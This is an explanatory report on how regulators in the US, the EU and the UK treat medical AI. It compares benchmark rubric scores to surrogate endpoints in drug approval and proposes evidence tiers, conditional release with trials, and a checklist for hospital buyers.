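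A company with an accelerated approval must run a confirmatory trial that measures the clinical benefit. If the trial succeeds, the approval becomes a traditional one, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*. If it fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Among cancer drugs whose benefit was confirmed, the median time from accelerated approval to confirmation is about three years, the FDA reports in its draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025).

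BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials 'Underway'* describes how delays in these trials have drawn particular criticism. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a trial be underway before it approves the drug, and to set enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must now report progress about every 180 days, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if a company does not pursue its trial diligently.

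In the draft guidance, the FDA generally counts a trial as underway only if it has begun enrolling patients and looks likely to finish on time. The agency may require full enrolment before approval, because patients have less reason to join or stay in a trial once they can get the drug from their doctor. A single trial can also support accelerated approval with early results on the surrogate, then continue until it has measured the benefit.

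Public Citizen, a US consumer group, wants the FDA to accept only validated surrogates for accelerated approval and to have the evidence published in medical journals. Accepting only validated surrogates would end the programme's distinction between validated and unvalidated surrogates, and so remove most of the reason for having it. Publishing the evidence would take little effort and would let outsiders check the agency's judgment.

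A rubric score is not a validated surrogate. Whether it is reasonably likely to predict a benefit depends on its context of use, meaning the users, task, setting and decision. Nothing published so far justifies treating it as reasonably likely to do so when choosing between two leading models. The evidence is stronger for telling a very poor model from a good one, but it still comes from the text of the answers rather than from patients.

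### Which medical AI escapes review

The FDA regulates medical AI as a device, if it regulates it at all, and US law excludes some software for clinicians from the definition of a device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's January 2026 guidance on decision support, sets out four conditions that such software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
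- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The 2026 revision also relaxed the rules for software that offers a single recommendation. Such software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can qualify, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment. Its commissioner at the time presented it as a way to promote innovation in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point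 out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance never specifically mentions AI.

A tool like AI Consult might therefore reach US clinics without any FDA review. The exclusion assumes that clinicians can weigh a recommendation for themselves, but reviewers in the Kenyan trial thought most of the officers' decisions to follow or ignore red alerts were unjustified. Doctors might do better, but the exclusion doesn't require evidence that they do.

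Software that advises patients does not qualify for the exclusion. CITI Program, a training organisation, calls it "generally device territory", and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* page (2026) says that existing device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers. But under one of those policies, the FDA does not regulate low-risk general wellness products, and it kept that policy in a January 2026 revision, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026). The maker's stated purpose also matters. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which helps keep it out of device review even though people ask it about both.

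Also in January, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports. That guidance had recommended that makers show, among other things, that a program's output was associated with the patient's actual condition.

### Benchmarks in the FDA's plans

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in which benchmarks have a large role. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not set out what evidence companies will need. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away, and that the FDA has not settled which AI functions are devices.

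The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the AI acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Evaluation would then resemble a doctor's training, with exams first and supervised practice afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the fullest account of the details. The exams are benchmarks covering up to ten elements, and the practice is "clinical confirmation", for which the FDA lists five methods in order of rigour:

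1. running the AI on past patients' data
2. running it alongside real care with its output hidden
3. testing it with actors who play patients
4. having clinicians judge its output on real cases
5. a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

Several of the ten elements would fill gaps in existing rubrics. One covers doses that depend on weight or kidney function, and HealthBench's criteria usually miss wrong doses. Another covers urgent cases. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA is considering the harm of sending too few people to hospital and also of sending too many, which causes anxiety and needless care. The agency would also test the product as patients and clinicians will use it, not just the underlying model.

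The FDA would want graders, including AI graders, to be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the model. OpenAI's practice of grading its own models with GPT-4.1 would not meet that standard. But independence would not improve the grading criteria, and the FDA acknowledges that benchmarking "may not fully establish" how a device will perform in real clinical use.

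The most consequential use of a score may come after approval. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned changes to a device and how the company will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For generative AI, the FDA is considering letting a company rerun the original benchmarks after a change. If passing them were enough to allow an update, the benchmark score would in effect be the surrogate endpoint for every update, although no trial has shown that it predicts an update's effect on patients.

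### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. There is no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. The maker must provide clinical evidence, but this need not come from a randomised trial. The AI Act will add duties on data quality, accuracy and human oversight for many of these devices, but those duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy, but nothing in it lets a benchmark score replace clinical evidence.

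In Great Britain, regulations from 2002 have placed much standalone software in the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has said it plans to move more of it into higher classes. NICE's evidence standards for digital health technologies are not law, but they help the health service decide what to buy. Products with riskier functions need more evidence to meet them. For software that guides diagnosis or treatment, NICE expects studies that support the claimed benefit and a plan to track performance after adoption.

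None of these regulators accepts a rubric score as proof that patients benefit. Regulators never review much of the advice people get from AI, which is a larger gap.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

The tiers below are a proposal, and no regulator applies them. They use the FDA's two measures of risk and several of its examples. They also draw on *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), which argues that evidence should be sufficient for a defined purpose at a given level of autonomy.

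| What the AI does | Example | Evidence before general release |
|---|---|---|
| Explains general information | What an MRI scan involves | Rubric score, planted-error tests and error counts on real questions |
| Advises someone, and a mistake would do little harm | Which cream to use on a poison ivy rash | The above, plus tests showing that real users make better decisions |
| Advises someone, and a mistake could do serious harm | Whether chest pain needs emergency care | The above, plus patient outcomes from a randomised trial, or conditional release |
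| Acts by itself, and a mistake would do little harm | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | The same |
| Acts by itself, and a mistake could do serious harm | Ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke | Patient outcomes from a randomised trial, with no conditional release |

A rubric score alone should be used only to rule a model out. A model that fails to recognise an emergency in a tidy test conversation is unlikely to do better with a frightened user who leaves out half the symptoms. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model will help patients, because so much can still go wrong between the model's answer and the patient's outcome. Buyers should read some of the answers before rejecting a model, since a low score can also come from short answers or a harsh grader.

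Ye and colleagues list HealthBench among the benchmarks for decision support, the level at which a system makes recommendations about a patient. HealthBench is a reasonable test at that level but not a sufficient one, because the models that Bean and colleagues tested performed far better alone than people did when using them.

### Conditional release with an expiry date

Conditional release would adapt accelerated approval to AI advice. It should be easiest to get where patients have few alternatives, as it is for drugs. Suppose a clinic network wants to offer an AI triage tool in a region with few doctors. A regulator could allow it on these terms:

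- A confirmatory trial is enrolling patients on the day of release, and chance decides which clinicians or patients get the tool first.
- The developer has registered the outcome, the number of patients and a completion date, for example treatment failure within 14 days and a date 18 months away.
- The developer keeps the model fixed during the trial or lists the permitted changes in advance.
- An independent board reads a sample of conversations and can stop the trial.
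- Permission ends on the completion date unless the results meet a rule that everyone agreed beforehand.

The last term is stricter than drug law, under which an approval continues until the FDA withdraws it. An automatic end would give the developer a reason to finish on time.

The rule should set numerical thresholds. If a trial had 20,400 patients per group, the size calculated earlier for a trial that randomises clinicians, and the failure rate were 2%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.7 failures per 1,000 patients. The tool could receive full permission if the whole 95% interval showed fewer failures. It could receive one extension, with more patients, if the interval at least ruled out more than 5 extra failures per 1,000. Otherwise the permission would lapse.

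A tool that made no difference would meet the condition for an extension about three times in four. But 5 extra failures per 1,000 would be a 25% increase, which many people would consider too great a risk. A tighter limit would require a larger trial.

It is unclear whether the FDA could impose such terms on software. The agency did not address its legal powers in the discussion paper, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks controls after release may require new powers. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* describes a proposal for a public-private board that could certify clinical AI and revoke the certification. A hospital can write the same terms into its contract with the developer without a new law.

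### The dispute over delay

There are strong arguments against requiring trials before release. A trial of one model may finish after its developer has replaced it. Huge numbers of people already ask chatbots about their health, so withholding a medical product may leave them with one that nobody has tested for medicine. Where there is no doctor to see, mediocre advice may be better than none. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers and has lobbied for lighter review, but it makes fair points too. A study before release tests one version on one population and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring after release catches failures that nobody predicted.

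Business groups also worry about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could keep useful tools from patients.

The main counterargument comes from the history of drug approvals. Only 20 of the 46 accelerated cancer approvals mentioned earlier had a confirmed benefit after more than five years. A company that is already selling its product has less to gain from a trial, and once everyone can get the product, there is no comparison group. The lack of a comparison group would be a worse problem for AI, because a developer can switch every user to a new model overnight.

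In an invented example, a health service with 1.2 million visits a year can introduce a new AI tool. There is a 50% chance that the tool prevents 2 treatment failures per 1,000 visits and a 50% chance that it causes 1 extra failure per 1,000. A year-long trial would show which is true, and the service would then keep the tool only if it helped.

| Policy | Failures prevented in year 1 | In years 2 and 3 | Expected total |
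|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to everyone, with no trial | 600 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Wait a year for a trial elsewhere | 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Give it to a random half, then decide | 300 | 2,400 | 2,700 |

Releasing the tool to a random half does best here because some patients benefit at once and the service still learns whether to keep it. It also does better than waiting whenever the tool's expected effect is positive. But the more good reason a service has before release to believe the tool helps, the weaker the case for withholding it from anyone. If the chance that it helps were 90%, giving it to everyone would prevent 6,120 failures over the three years, compared with 5,340 for the random half.

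The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The kind of monitoring matters more than the amount. The FDA suggests rerunning the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real output, and watching for drift in performance. These checks would detect a model that got worse, but they could easily miss one that had been harming patients in the same way since its release, because none of them measures what happens to patients. Accelerated approval requires more, since its confirmatory trials measure the clinical benefit itself.

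The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. The American Hospital Association has separately urged the agency not to make monitoring "overly burdensome" or extend it to decision support that is not a device (24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*). Small hospitals lack the staff for monitoring. But developers cannot measure patient outcomes without hospitals' records, so hospitals will have to do some of the monitoring if they want to know whether the tools help.

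### A checklist for hospital buyers

This checklist is also a proposal, based on the FDA's ideas, the staged evaluation that Raman and colleagues propose, and lessons from the studies described earlier. A vendor should be able to answer most of it in writing.

1. **Use.** Who will use the AI, for which decisions, and what happens if it is wrong?
2. **Legal status.** Has a regulator reviewed it for this use? If not, which exemption does the vendor rely on?
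3. **Version.** Do the published scores come from the exact product on offer, including its instructions and tools?
4. **Score.** Which grader produced it, how long were the answers, and did the developer train the model on similar rubrics?
5. **Errors.** How often does the AI give a wrong dose or tell an urgent patient to wait, and does the score fall when it does?
6. **Local test.** How does it perform on a sample of the hospital's own cases, with its output hidden from staff?
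7. **Users.** Do people make better decisions with it than with what they use now?
8. **Outcomes.** Has any trial measured patients' health, with which version, and how wide is the confidence interval?
9. **Updates.** Will the vendor give notice of a new model, and can the hospital keep some patients on the old one for comparison?
10. **Exit.** Who is liable for harm, and which result would end the contract?

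Few vendors could answer the eighth question well today. A hospital might still buy a product for low-risk uses, or introduce it in a randomly chosen half of its clinics. The fourth and ninth questions are easy for a vendor to answer, so a refusal should count against the product.

### Testing America.gov

The White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers health questions among others, on 29 September 2026. The same day, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder, an infectious disease specialist, asked the chatbot 37 questions about vaccines, autism and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and others wrong.

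The first item on the checklist is already difficult. Explaining how a vaccine works gives general information, but answering whether a child should have one directs a decision that can have serious consequences. The FDA suggests patient-facing tools may deserve a higher risk rating because patients cannot check the answers. It also suggests that telling people to talk to their doctor does not make an answer less directive. By that reasoning, some of America.gov's answers belong in the tier that calls for outcome data or conditional release.

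America.gov seems to have no public rubric score, user study or outcome trial, so it fails the items on scores, users and outcomes. Gounder's test is a useful spot check on errors, but it covered only 37 answers. Even if all of them had been sound, the true rate of bad answers could have been as high as 8%.

The government's main assurance is that answers come "only from official government sources". This should reduce invented studies, but it also makes the answers depend on what the agencies publish. Kennedy oversees one of the agencies the chatbot cites, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its autism page to dispute the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, despite many large studies that found no link. A rubric that rewarded agreement with official sources would give full marks to an answer that repeated that page.

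The government is better placed than most developers to find out whether its chatbot helps. It could show a random half of consenting users the chatbot and the other half links to the same official pages, then compare what they decide to do. For those on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, it could also use claims records it already holds to compare later hospital admissions.
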